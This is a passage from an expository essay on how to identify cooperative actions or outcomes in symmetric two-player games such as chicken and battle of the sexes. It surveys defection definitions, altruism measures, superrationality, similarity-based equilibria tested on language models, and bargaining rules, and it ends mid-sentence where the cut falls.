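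The same convention can be used to classify all symmetric two-by-two games. C is the action that the players would rather both take, and each class is defined by the order of the payoffs R, S, T and P and the order of the totals 2R, T + S and 2P. Without ties, there are 20 possible combinations. Chicken A and Chicken B fall into different classes because their totals are ordered differently, although each driver ranks the four outcomes the same way in both games. The Prisoner's Dilemma splits similarly, since T + S can exceed 2R there too. Battle of the sexes has a tie, so it lies on the border between Hero and Leader.

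*On the suitability of the 2 x 2 games* instead groups chicken with battle of the sexes as "pre-emption" games. In both, either player can gain by pre-empting the other, but both do badly if both try. This grouping doesn't identify a cooperative action.

In games with many steps, researchers have to choose the label before they can compute R, T, S and P. Leibo and colleagues studied a computer game called Gathering, in which two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. They labeled policies that seldom fire as cooperative and policies that often fire as defecting. They then played the two kinds against each other and found that the average payoffs formed a Prisoner's Dilemma, which confirmed that the labels they had chosen made sense.

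### Defection as a move from a given outcome

*What counts as defection?* (Turner, 2020) defines defection without first naming a cooperative action. Turner credits the formal definition to Michael Dennis, who co-wrote the DUPOC paper. A player defects from a given pair of strategies by switching to an action that raises their own payoff but lowers the sum of both players' payoffs, weighted by how much each player counts.

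Suppose both players count equally. In Chicken A, a driver who leaves mutual concession raises their own payoff from 3 to 4 but lowers the total from 6 to 5, so insisting is a defection. In Chicken B, the same move raises the driver's payoff from 3 to 7 and the total from 6 to 8, so it is not a defection. This definition therefore labels a move from a given outcome, not an action.

If the other player randomises, the answer depends on how likely that player is to concede. The table shows when insisting (or defecting, in the Prisoner's Dilemma) meets each part of the definition.

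| Probability that the other player concedes | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken A | Chicken B | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insisting raises the player's own payoff | any | above 1/2 | above 1/5 | above 1/3 |
| Insisting lowers the total | any | any | below 4/5 | below 1/2 |
| Insisting is a defection | any | above 1/2 | between 1/5 and 4/5 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |

Turner proves that defection is possible in every game of chicken, but in some versions, such as Chicken B, only when the other player randomises.

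Switching from insisting to conceding is never a defection in these games, so insisting could be labeled D. But that label doesn't tell players which outcome to aim for. If both players in battle of the sexes avoid D, they miss each other and get 0.

Turner says that players cooperate when they keep to their strategies despite an opportunity to defect. Players have no such opportunity in a Nash equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing only their own strategy. By this standard, two people who meet at the Bach concert are not cooperating, and neither are two drivers in a pure equilibrium of chicken. The definition fits outcomes that players are tempted to leave, but in battle of the sexes the problem is agreeing on a concert in the first place.

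Turner acknowledges that the definition also assumes the two players' payoffs are comparable. If all of driver 2's payoffs in Chicken A are halved, the total is 4.5 both before and after driver 1 leaves mutual concession, so the move is no longer a defection. Someone has to choose how to weight each player's payoffs, and Turner mentions a bargaining process as one possible source of the weights.

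Someone also has to choose the starting point. To apply the definition to Gathering, Turner suggests picking a desired pair of policies that don't fire the beam, then checking which departures from that pair are defections. He notes that this still leaves a free parameter.

### Doing what is best for the other player

The mathematician Claude Berge introduced another kind of equilibrium in 1957. In a two-player Berge equilibrium, each player's action maximizes the other player's payoff, given what the other does, whereas in a Nash equilibrium it maximizes the player's own. Colman and colleagues prove that the Berge equilibria of a two-player game are the Nash equilibria of the same game with the players' payoffs swapped.

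In chicken, a driver who concedes always raises the other driver's payoff, from S to R if the other concedes and from P to T if the other insists. Mutual concession is therefore the only Berge equilibrium in both Chicken A and Chicken B, as mutual cooperation is in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

This suggests labeling as C the action that is always better for the other player, which requires R > S and T > P. The rule uses only each player's own ranking of the outcomes, so halving one player's payoffs doesn't change the label. But this also means that the labels are the same in both versions of chicken, and the rule selects mutual concession even in Chicken B, where a coin flip is better for both drivers.

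The rule gives no cooperate label in battle of the sexes because R is less than S. A player who goes to the other's favourite concert is better off if the other insists on going there too. Both outcomes in which the players meet are Berge equilibria, but mutual concession is not.

Two people who each cared only about the other's payoff would still struggle to meet. Swapping the players' payoffs in battle of the sexes leaves the game the same, except that each player now prefers to meet at the other's original favourite. In the mixed equilibrium they would again meet only four times in nine, and they would miss each other mostly because each had gone to the other's original favourite.

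Some games have no Berge equilibrium in pure strategies. Colman and colleagues give an example from Allan Gibbard in which two people who live together each paint a bedroom white or yellow. One wants the colours to match and the other wants them to differ, so whatever they choose, one of them could do better if the other repainted. At least one Berge equilibrium exists in each of the 12 symmetric two-by-two games in which the players rank the outcomes differently and without ties. For larger games, the first existence theorems outside the Russian literature appeared in 2004 and 2005, but later papers showed that their conditions were not sufficient.

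A Berge equilibrium can be bad for both players. One of the 12 games has the payoffs (R, T, S, P) = (3, 1, 4, 2). A player who chooses D instead of C always raises the other player's payoff by 1 and lowers their own by 2. The only Berge equilibrium is for both to play D, which gives each player 2, although both would get 3 by playing C. Konstantin Vaisman proposed ruling out such equilibria by also requiring that each player get at least as much as they could guarantee for themselves, which is 3 in this game. Mutual concession in chicken and both meeting points in battle of the sexes meet this condition.

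Colman and colleagues point to a different weakness, which appears in a game called Hi-Lo. Two players get 2 each if both choose H, 1 each if both choose L, and nothing if they choose differently. Both matching outcomes are Berge equilibria, so the concept gives no reason to prefer H, the obvious choice. Colman and colleagues argue that players can solve Hi-Lo by asking what is best for the team and doing their part, but that this gives no answer when several outcomes are equally good for the team, as the two meeting points are in battle of the sexes.

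Colman and colleagues see Berge equilibrium as a model of what altruistic players would do. As evidence of such altruism, they cite an experiment in which participants knew that their partner had already defected in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Forty-five per cent of those whom the researchers had led to feel empathy for the partner still cooperated, compared with none in the control group. In chicken, however, mutual concession requires both drivers to be altruistic.

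### How much altruism a game requires

In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011), Apt and Schäfer ask how much players would have to care about the total payoff for an outcome with the largest total to be stable. They add α times the total to each player's own payoff. A game's *selfishness level* is the smallest α ≥ 0 at which some pure Nash equilibrium of the adjusted game has the largest possible total.

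In Chicken A, mutual concession has the largest total, 6. With the added term, each driver gets 3 + 6α from mutual concession, and a driver who insists instead gets 4 + 5α. Mutual concession is therefore an equilibrium when α is at least 1, so the selfishness level is 1. In any game of chicken where mutual concession has the largest total, the selfishness level is the gain to the driver who insists divided by the fall in the total. Turner's definition uses the same two quantities. By the same calculation, the selfishness level of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs (3, 4, 0, 1) is 1/2.

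The selfishness level of Chicken B is 0 because the largest total payoff, 8, occurs when one driver insists and the other concedes, which is already a Nash equilibrium. Apt and Schäfer also get 0 in their battle of the sexes example, because both pure equilibria have the largest total, 3.

Players can still have a conflict to resolve when the selfishness level is 0, as raising T in Chicken A shows. The level is 1 when T is 4, 3 when T is 4.5 and 19 when T is 4.9, but it drops to 0 when T reaches 5. It drops because the total payoff is now as large when only one driver gives way as when both do, and that outcome is stable without altruism. The drivers are no more willing to give way than before.

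The measure leaves out who gets the better role. In Chicken B, the total is the same whichever driver insists, but they crash if each plays their part in the equilibrium they prefer. The definition only requires that *some* equilibrium has the largest total, so it doesn't account for the risk that the players end up at a different outcome. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring this of every equilibrium, but concluded that the resulting measure isn't always meaningful.

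The selfishness level also depends on comparing payoffs between players. Multiplying everyone's payoffs by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. But halving only driver 2's payoffs in Chicken A lowers it from 1 to 0, because the equilibrium where driver 1 insists and driver 2 concedes then ties for the largest total payoff.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*. They let players promise each other a share of their payoffs, and ask how much each can keep while still making it a dominant strategy to play for the highest total payoff, so that neither has to guess what the other will do. In Chicken A, this works if each driver hands over a third.

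In Chicken B and battle of the sexes, no equal exchange of shares can make one player concede and the other insist. The exchange keeps the game symmetric, so an action that strictly dominates for one player also does for the other, and both would take it. If the players share everything equally in battle of the sexes, each gets 1.5 at whichever concert they both attend. Their interests no longer conflict, but each still has to guess which concert the other will choose.

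## Reasoning from symmetry instead of labels

The only clue two players have to each other's choice is that they both face the same game. If they reason equally well, each can expect the other to reach the same answer. This suggests choosing the strategy that would be best if both players used it, a rule that works even when no option is labeled "cooperate".

### One rule and three reasons for it

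Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, called this kind of reasoning *superrationality* in 1983. According to LessWrong, an online forum, he coined the word rather than argue about what "rational" means. He explained it through the Prisoner's Dilemma and other examples but never published a full theory. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* quotes his premise: "If reasoning dictates an answer, then everyone should independently come to that answer." In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that either both players cooperate or both defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so both cooperate.

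The economist John Roemer, who proposed Kantian equilibrium in 2010, based it on ethics. In its simplest form, each player uses the strategy that they would most like everyone to use. The name refers to Kant's principle of acting only on rules that one could want everyone to follow. Kantian equilibrium is advice for people who want to act together, and it doesn't depend on one player's reasoning predicting the other's.

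Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas*, argue that the reasoning behind Nash equilibrium is inconsistent. Game theorists assume that all players are rational and know this about each other, but they test a Nash equilibrium by supposing that one player changes strategy while the other, who is equally rational and in the same position, does not. In a *co-action equilibrium*, each player instead maximises their payoff on the assumption that both will use the same strategy.

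All three approaches lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, but they can differ in other symmetric games. According to Sasidevan and Sinha, Hofstadter's players always take the same action, whereas players using co-action randomise if the temptation to defect is high enough. Hofstadter's argument and the co-action argument no longer apply if the other player reasons differently. A Kantian still has a reason to follow the rule in that case, but may get a low payoff. For example, a driver who concedes in Chicken A gets 1 if the other driver insists.

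### The best common strategy

Suppose that both players independently concede with probability p. Both then concede with probability p², both insist with probability (1 − p)², and each of the two remaining outcomes has probability p(1 − p). Each player's average payoff is

W(p) = p²R + p(1 − p)(S + T) + (1 − p)²P.

P is 0 in both versions of chicken and in battle of the sexes, so W(p) is largest at p = (S + T) / (2(S + T − R)), or at p = 1 if that fraction is greater than 1.

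| | Chicken A | Chicken B | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| W(p) | 5p − 2p² | 8p − 5p² | 3p − 3p² |
| Best common probability of conceding | 1 | 0.8 | 1/2 |
| Payoff to each | 3 | 3.2 | 0.75 |
| Payoff to each from a fair coin flip between the pure equilibria | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

Always conceding is best exactly when 2R is at least S + T, the condition that separates Chicken A from Chicken B. The rule therefore agrees with the conventional label where that label works, and otherwise gives a probability of conceding.

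The best common strategy is also individually rational in any symmetric game, because no strategy can guarantee a player more than it earns against itself. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, proves this for Hofstadter's superrational outcomes. The paper also proves that these outcomes survive a procedure by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass that repeatedly removes any action whose best payoff is lower than another action's worst.

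The rule does worse than a coin flip in the last two columns of the table because exactly one player concedes with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2. In battle of the sexes, the players therefore meet at most half the time. In Chicken B, exactly one driver concedes in 32 per cent of encounters, both concede in 64 per cent, and they crash in 4 per cent.

The gap widens as the prize for insisting grows. Sasidevan and Sinha show that when T becomes very large, the best common probability of conceding approaches 1/2 and the average payoff approaches T/4. A fair coin would give about T/2. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, which they use for comparison, both drivers almost always insist and so crash in nearly every encounter. Their average payoff would approach S, rather than the crash payoff P that Sasidevan and Sinha state, because the payoff is so large in the rare encounters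 where the other driver concedes. Co-action still gives a much higher payoff, since T/4 keeps growing while S stays the same.

The two kinds of equilibrium also respond differently to small changes. Sasidevan and Sinha (2015), in *A dynamical view of different solution paradigms in two-person symmetric games*, model players who revise their strategies in small steps as they think the game through. If each player treats the other's strategy as fixed, the mixed equilibrium of chicken is unstable, and the players drift towards an equilibrium in which one driver insists and the other concedes. If each expects the other to make the same change, they settle on the best common strategy, which is to concede with probability 2/3 when T = 3.5, R = 1, S = 0.5 and P = 0.

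Sasidevan and Sinha support co-action by citing experiments in which people chose the cooperative action about half the time in single rounds of chicken. This is weak evidence unless we know the payoffs. In Chicken A, a rate of one half would exactly match the mixed Nash equilibrium and contradict co-action, which requires both drivers to concede every time.

### What counts as the same strategy

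Symmetric reasoning works without knowing which action is cooperative, but it requires knowing which of player 1's actions corresponds to which of player 2's. The results above for battle of the sexes are based on "the same strategy" meaning that both players concede with the same probability. If it instead means that both go to the Bach concert with the same probability, z, player 1's average payoff is 2z² + (1 − z)², which is largest when z = 1, while player 2's is z² + 2(1 − z)², which is largest when z = 0.

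Under this reading, the best common strategy is "both go to Bach" for player 1 and "both go to Stravinsky" for player 2. If each acts on their own answer, player 1 ends up alone at Bach and player 2 alone at Stravinsky. Either strategy would guarantee that they meet if both followed it, but they disagree about which to use. If the actions are instead conceding and insisting, the players agree on the best common strategy, but they meet only half the time when they follow it.

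The same thing can happen in chicken. Suppose the drivers describe their options as "driver 1 goes first" and "driver 2 goes first". If both choose "driver 1 goes first", driver 1 goes straight and driver 2 swerves. Choosing the same option now gives the drivers different roles, but each driver prefers the option in which they go first.

The payoffs don't always determine which description is right. They arguably do in these games, because only one way of matching the actions makes each game player-symmetric, and Kundu and colleagues restrict their theory to such games. But if the two concert-goers split their winnings equally, each gets 1.5 at either concert and nothing if they miss each other, and the game is player-symmetric under both descriptions. If "the same strategy" means the same concert, they can be sure of meeting once they have settled on one. If it means the same choice between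 one's own favourite and the other's, they can meet at most half the time, for an average payoff of 0.75.

The outcome also depends on whether the players share only a strategy or their random numbers too. Sasidevan and Sinha stress that players who use the same strategy may still take different actions, because each randomises separately. Two copies of a program that also draw the same random numbers would always make the same move, so randomising would not help them. Their best payoff would be 3 in either version of chicken, by always conceding, and 0 in battle of the sexes.

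### When the players are only partly alike

Few players are exact copies of each other. Kundu and colleagues therefore introduce a number b between 0 and 1 to measure similarity. Suppose that both players use a strategy s and one of them considers switching to another strategy, s′. That player thinks that the other will make the same switch with probability b and will otherwise stay with s. The strategy s is a *b-similarity equilibrium* if no switch looks profitable on this assumption, that is, if for every s′

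u(s, s) ≥ (1 − b) · u(s′, s) + b · u(s′, s′),

where u(x, y) is a player's payoff from using x against y. When b is 0, this is the ordinary condition for a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. When b is 1, it selects the best common strategy.

In Chicken A, let x be the probability with which both drivers concede. If one driver concedes slightly more often, that driver's payoff changes at a rate of 1 − 2x if the other driver's probability stays the same, and at a rate of 5 − 4x if the other makes the same change. In equilibrium the weighted average (1 − b)(1 − 2x) + b(5 − 4x) must be zero, which gives x = (1 + 4b)/(2 + 2b). This probability reaches 1 at b = 1/2, and from there on both drivers always concede. The same method works for the other two games. Each cell below the formulas gives the probability of conceding, with each player's average payoff in brackets.

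| Similarity b | Chicken A | Chicken B | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | (1 + 4b)/(2 + 2b), at most 1 | (1 + 7b)/(5 + 5b) | (1 + 2b)/(3 + 3b) |
| 0 | 0.50 (2.00) | 0.20 (1.40) | 0.33 (0.67) |
| 0.25 | 0.80 (2.72) | 0.44 (2.55) | 0.40 (0.72) |
| 0.5 | 1 (3.00) | 0.60 (3.00) | 0.44 (0.74) |
| 0.75 | 1 (3.00) | 0.71 (3.16) | 0.48 (0.75) |
| 1 | 1 (3.00) | 0.80 (3.20) | 0.50 (0.75) |

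Similarity helps a lot in chicken, and players get most of the benefit by b = 0.5. It makes almost no difference in battle of the sexes, since even exact copies get only 0.75.

Mutual concession in chicken is stable when b is at least (T − R)/(R − S). The numerator is what a driver gains by insisting while the other still concedes, and the denominator is what that driver loses if the other starts to insist too. The threshold is 1/2 in Chicken A. In Chicken B it would be 2, which no degree of similarity can reach. The row for b = 0.5 matches the best equilibria of the similarity threshold policies, where the other player's behaviour shifts half as much as the deviating player's.

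Every symmetric game with two players and two actions has a b-similarity equilibrium, but some larger games have none. Kundu and colleagues give an example that resembles rock, paper, scissors. Each action earns 1 against itself, 2 against the action it beats and −2 against the action that beats it. If both players choose the same action, switching to the one that beats it earns 2 − b on average, which is more than 1 unless the players are exact copies. Randomising isn't stable either. It earns less than 1 on average, and a player can do better by settling on one action, because the other player may settle on it too and both would then earn 1.

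### Language models told that they are similar

Kundu and colleagues developed the concept to describe how language models respond when they learn that they resemble the other player. They tested five models in chicken: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B. The payoffs (R, T, S, P) were (0, 1, −1, −10). In the prompt, the researchers called the actions A0 and A1 and told the model to maximise its own points. They also told it that the other agent had the same information and that the two agents' decision-making was similar by a certain percentage, from 0 to 100 per cent. They chose these percentages without measuring any actual similarity. Each model gave a probability for each action, and the researchers collected ten answers per condition.

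When the prompt didn't mention similarity, most models conceded with a probability of 90 per cent, as in the mixed Nash equilibrium. When it gave a similarity score, most conceded more often, usually every time, but Claude conceded 70 to 90 per cent of the time at scores below 80 per cent. At a score of zero, Gemini's rate fell to 70 per cent and Gemma's to zero. Some models explained that if the other driver was completely different, they could go straight without risking that the other would do the same.

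The theory predicts much smaller changes. In the b-similarity equilibrium for these payoffs, each driver concedes with probability (9 + 11b)/(10 + 10b), which rises from 90 per cent at b = 0 to about 97 per cent at b = 0.5 and 100 per cent at b = 1. The models jump to certainty at low scores, whereas the theory predicts certainty only at b = 1. Gemma's response to a score of zero contradicts the theory, and two copies of Gemma that both received this score would crash. A score of zero means that the players decide independently, not that they do opposite things.

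This experiment also can't show what models would do in a game like Chicken B. Here T + S equals 2R, so mutual concession and a fair coin flip both have an average payoff of 0, and the drivers lose nothing by both conceding. Kundu and colleagues did not test battle of the sexes.

Their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments were a stricter test of the theory, which predicts a sudden switch from defecting to cooperating at a similarity of 50 per cent. Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, and they reached full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. With more reasoning effort, Gemini switched more abruptly and closer to the predicted point. The researchers also raised the benefit of cooperation, which lowers the predicted switching point to 20 or 10 per cent, and the models that responded to similarity began cooperating at lower scores.

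Another test suggests that some models react more to the word "similar" than to what it implies. Kundu and colleagues told models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which carry no information about how anyone makes decisions. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when the score was 100 per cent.

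### Players in different positions

Most games aren't symmetric, so players can't ask what would happen if both used the same strategy. Sasidevan and Sinha suggest sorting players into groups of similar members. Each player assumes the rest of their group will make the same choice they do, while the groups treat each other as opponents in an ordinary game. If there are only two players and they differ, each group has one member and the result is a Nash equilibrium.

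The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's *dependency equilibrium*, from 2007, doesn't require symmetry. It starts from a probability for every pair of actions, and these probabilities may make one player's choice informative about the other's. Each player evaluates an action by its expected payoff given that they take it. The probabilities form a dependency equilibrium if every action a player sometimes takes has the highest such payoff. For actions a player never takes, Spohn uses a limit of cases in which every pair has at least a small probability. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies, because one can suppose that a player who defected would find the other defecting too.

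The fair coin flip in battle of the sexes does not qualify. Player 1 expects 2 on the evenings when they go to Bach and 1 on the evenings when they go to Stravinsky. These payoffs would have to be equal, since player 1 does both. (The coin flip does pass the test for a correlated equilibrium, which asks only whether a player would gain by disobeying the coin.)

The same condition means that a player who sometimes concedes in a dependency equilibrium can't average more than the highest payoff from conceding, which is 3 in both versions of chicken and 1 in battle of the sexes. Two concert-goers can both reach this limit if they meet at Bach a third of the time, meet at Stravinsky a third of the time and otherwise each go to their own favourite. Their average of 1 each is more than the 0.75 from the best common strategy but less than the 1.5 from the coin. In Chicken B, the limit of 3 is lower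 than even the 3.2 that the drivers get by randomising separately. Both pure Nash equilibria are also dependency equilibria, so the concept doesn't determine which one the players should expect.

Ghislain Fourny's *perfectly transparent equilibrium* extends Hofstadter's argument in a different way. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* assumes that players would be rational and would predict each other correctly whatever they did. It then eliminates outcomes in rounds. Each round removes every outcome that gives either player less than the most that player could guarantee by choosing a single action, considering only the outcomes left from earlier rounds.

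In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so we can eliminate the two outcomes that give someone 0. Cooperating can then lead only to mutual cooperation, which guarantees 3, so we can eliminate mutual defection too. This leaves only mutual cooperation, and none of the steps relies on the game being symmetric. Fourny proves that at most one outcome can survive, that it is always Pareto-optimal, and that in symmetric games it matches Hofstadter's answer.

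In chicken, no outcome survives. Each driver in Chicken A can guarantee 1 by conceding, so the first round removes the crash. If a driver insists, the only outcome left is the one in which the other concedes, which pays the insisting driver 4. Both drivers can now "guarantee" themselves 4, but no outcome pays 4 to both, so the second round removes everything. The same happens in Chicken B, with 7 in place of 4. Each driver concludes that it is safe to insist because a crash would be irrational, but if both insist, they crash.

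Battle of the sexes falls outside the theory, which excludes ties between payoffs. Changing the payoffs slightly to break the ties, as the paper suggests, doesn't help, because no outcome survives however one ranks the two outcomes in which the players fail to meet. About a quarter of the 12 million games with three actions per player that Fourny examined had no perfectly transparent equilibrium.

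*Superrationality in arbitrary games* (Kosoy, 2015) uses a notion called thermodynamic equilibrium. In a comment, Paul Christiano asked whether it differs meaningfully from proper equilibrium, an older refinement of Nash equilibrium in which players are much less likely to make serious mistakes than minor ones. Kosoy replied that one important case is games with infinitely many strategies, where she thought proper equilibrium could not easily be used instead. In chicken and battle of the sexes, all three Nash equilibria are proper, so proper equilibrium doesn't determine which player takes which role. If the two notions coincide in such small games, neither does thermodynamic equilibrium.

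### The causal objection

Superrational players treat their own choice as evidence of what the other player will do. Causal decision theorists reject this because they judge an action only by what it causes, whereas evidential decision theorists also consider what it is evidence for.

The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor foresaw that the chooser would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Causal theorists take both boxes, because the money is already in place and the two together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Evidential theorists take only the opaque box, because people who do so find $1,000,000 in it. A Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of oneself has the same structure, because a player's choice reveals what the copy will do but doesn't cause it.

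In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a causal theorist always defects. In chicken, their choice depends on what they expect the other player to do. If they expect the other player to use the strategy that would be best for both to use, they have a reason to use a different one. In both versions of chicken, insisting then has a higher expected payoff than conceding. The same is true in battle of the sexes, where insisting has an expected payoff of 1 and conceding 0.5 against someone who concedes half the time.

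Sasidevan and Sinha would reply that an equally rational opponent would think the same way and insist too. But this doesn't show that players should choose the best common strategy. In the mixed Nash equilibrium of chicken, both drivers use the same strategy, each can foresee that the other will use it, and neither has a reason to change. Knowing that both players will reach the same conclusion doesn't determine what that conclusion is. For example, when GPT 5.4 mini was told in the Prisoner's Dilemma that the other agent was 100 per cent similar, it reasoned that defecting was dominant and that both players would therefore defect.

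*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* replies that causation is the wrong test. Following the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, it argues that one event can depend on another without being caused by it. Its example is a pair of entangled particles. If the measurement of one had come out differently, the measurement of the other would have too, although neither affects the other. If two drivers' decisions are linked in this way, "had I insisted, the other driver would have insisted too" can be true. A causal theorist can accept that such links are possible and still ask why two drivers should believe their decisions are linked.

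The game theorist Ken Binmore objected to the rule on different grounds. He argued that it turns two separate decisions into one collective decision by considering only the outcomes in which both players do the same thing. Sasidevan and Sinha answer that their players can reach every outcome in the table because they may randomise. The players' actions can therefore differ, but they still compare only pairs of identical strategies, so Binmore's objection applies to their choice of strategy. A Kantian could accept Binmore's description, since the rule is meant to have players choose as a group.

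The link between the decisions is easiest to defend for computer programs. Kundu and colleagues point out that two AI agents may choose using the same model, so their choices can't be treated as independent. They offer b-similarity equilibrium mainly as a description of how language models behave, and don't claim that sharing a model settles what an ideally rational agent should do. They acknowledge that a causal decision theorist who sees the similarity only as correlation would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma at any value of b.

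## Choosing a cooperative outcome instead of a cooperative action

Two people who agree to let a coin decide between Bach and Stravinsky have a cooperative plan, although neither concert is the "cooperative" choice. Bargaining theory, the study of how people divide the gains from an agreement, starts with the pairs of payoffs that the players could reach together and gives criteria for choosing one. The players then work out which actions would produce that pair, so no action has to be labeled cooperative in advance.

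### Turning a game into a bargaining problem

A bargaining problem consists of the set of payoff pairs the players could reach by agreement and the *disagreement point*, the pair they get if they fail to agree. If the players can use a *shared lottery*, a random draw that both observe and act on, the set includes every weighted average of the payoff pairs in the payoff table. A bargaining rule takes the set and the disagreement point and picks one payoff pair.

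In Chicken A, the Pareto-optimal pairs lie on two straight lines, from (4, 1) to (3, 3) and from (3, 3) to (1, 4). In Chicken B, they lie on a single line from (7, 1) to (1, 7). This line passes through (4, 4), so mutual concession, at (3, 3), is no longer a candidate. The difference between the two versions caused trouble for every attempt to label the actions, but here it only changes the shape of the Pareto-optimal set.

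The payoff table doesn't determine the disagreement point, which is what happens if the players fail to agree. Two drivers who can't agree might crash and get 0 each, fall back on their minimax payoffs of 1, or play the mixed equilibrium. In a symmetric game, which of these we choose rarely matters as long as both players get the same payoff. But an uneven disagreement point can settle who concedes before the bargaining starts. Suppose everyone expects driver 1 to go straight unless the drivers agree otherwise. Disagreement in Chicken B then gives driver 1 a payoff of 7 and driver 2 a payoff of 1. No lottery can improve on this for one driver without hurting the other, so the drivers have nothing to bargain over.

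### Four rules for picking an outcome

John Nash proposed the best-known rule in 1950. If the players' payoffs are u₁ and u₂ and their disagreement payoffs are d₁ and d₂, they should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). Nash proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Pareto optimality: the rule always picks a Pareto-optimal agreement.
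- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both players get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change which agreement the rule picks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing agreements that the rule would not have picked doesn't change its choice.

The last axiom is the most disputed. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with a monotonicity axiom, which says that new possible agreements never hurt a player as long as each player's best possible payoff stays the same. Their rule gives both players the same fraction of the largest gain each could get.

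The egalitarian rule, which Kalai introduced in 1977, gives both players the same gain over the disagreement point. It satisfies a stronger form of monotonicity, in which adding possible agreements never hurts either player, even if the best possible payoffs change. It also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not scale invariance, because equal gains are meaningful only if the players' payoffs are on a common scale.

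The utilitarian rule selects the outcome with the largest sum of payoffs. It also requires the players' payoffs to be on a common scale, although adding a constant to one player's payoffs does not change which outcome it selects. The choice does not depend on the disagreement point.

With a symmetric disagreement point such as (0, 0), the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules select the same outcome in each of the three standard games. In Chicken A, both drivers swerve and get 3 each. In the other two games, a fair coin decides who concedes, which gives each player an expected payoff of 4 in Chicken B and 1.5 in battle of the sexes. The utilitarian rule also selects mutual concession in Chicken A. In Chicken B, however, the total payoff is 8 whenever exactly one driver insists, so always letting driver 1 go first is as good by this rule as flipping a coin. In battle of the sexes,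 every lottery between the two concerts has a total of 3, so the rule doesn't choose among them either.

### An unequal battle of the sexes

The rules lead to different outcomes when the game is asymmetric. Suppose that meeting at Bach now gives player 1 a payoff of 4 and player 2 a payoff of 1, while meeting at Stravinsky gives them 1 and 2. Both get nothing if they miss each other or fail to agree. If a shared lottery sends them to Bach with probability p, player 1 averages 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p and player 2 averages p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p.

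If the players go to Bach with probability p, their expected payoffs are 1 + 3p and 2 − p. The Nash rule maximises the product, 2 + 5p − 3p², which is largest at p = 5/6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both players the same share of their best possible payoffs, which are 4 and 2. Setting (1 + 3p)/4 equal to (2 − p)/2 gives p = 3/5, and each player gets 70 per cent of their best payoff. The egalitarian rule makes the payoffs equal, so p = 1/4. The utilitarian rule maximises the total, 3 + 2p, so they always go to Bach.

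Zero may be too pessimistic a disagreement point, because each player can guarantee a positive expected payoff even against a hostile partner. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 4/5 by going to Bach with probability 1/5, and player 1 can hold player 2 to 2/3 by going to Bach with probability 2/3. These minimax payoffs are also the players' payoffs in the mixed equilibrium. The table compares the results using zero and using the minimax payoffs as the disagreement point.

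| Rule | Probability of Bach, disagreement at (0, 0) | Payoffs | Probability of Bach, disagreement at the minimax pair | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 5/6 | 3.50, 1.17 | 19/30 | 2.90, 1.37 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 3/5 | 2.80, 1.40 | 5/9 | 2.67, 1.44 |
| Egalitarian | 1/4 | 1.75, 1.75 | 17/60 | 1.85, 1.72 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 4, 1 | 1 | 4, 1 |

The new disagreement point helps player 2 under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules but helps player 1 under the egalitarian rule, because the rules measure the minimax payoffs differently. The egalitarian rule uses the payoffs as they are, and player 1's 0.8 is more than player 2's 0.67. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule uses each payoff as a share of that player's best possible payoff, which is 20 per cent for player 1 and 33 per cent for player 2. The Nash rule uses the rate at which the lottery trades one player's payoff for the other's. Each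 unit that player 2 gives up gives player 1 three, so player 2's 0.67 counts as 2, which is more than player 1's 0.8.

The choice of scale matters just as much for the other two rules. If we divide all of player 1's payoffs by 4, Bach gives both players a payoff of 1, and Stravinsky gives player 1 a payoff of 0.25 and player 2 a payoff of 2. This doesn't change player 1's preferences. With disagreement at (0, 0), the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky probabilities don't change either, but the egalitarian rule now always picks Bach and the utilitarian rule always picks Stravinsky.

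The disputed axiom also makes a practical difference here. Suppose the players can no longer choose Bach with a probability above 5/6. The Nash rule still picks 5/6. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lowers the probability from 3/5 to 10/19, or about 0.53, because player 1's best possible payoff has fallen to 3.5. Supporters of the two rules disagree about whether player 1 should lose anything when the players lose the option of an agreement they weren't going to make.

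Experiments did not consistently support any of the rules as a description of how people bargain. Many participants looked for a simple agreement that benefited both sides.

### The coco value

If the players can pay each other, they can choose the outcome with the largest total and divide it however they like. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, propose a division based on splitting the game into two parts. In the shared-interest part, each outcome gives both players the average of their original payoffs. The zero-sum part contains what is left, so one player's gain is the other's loss. If an outcome pays a to player 1 and b to player 2, then

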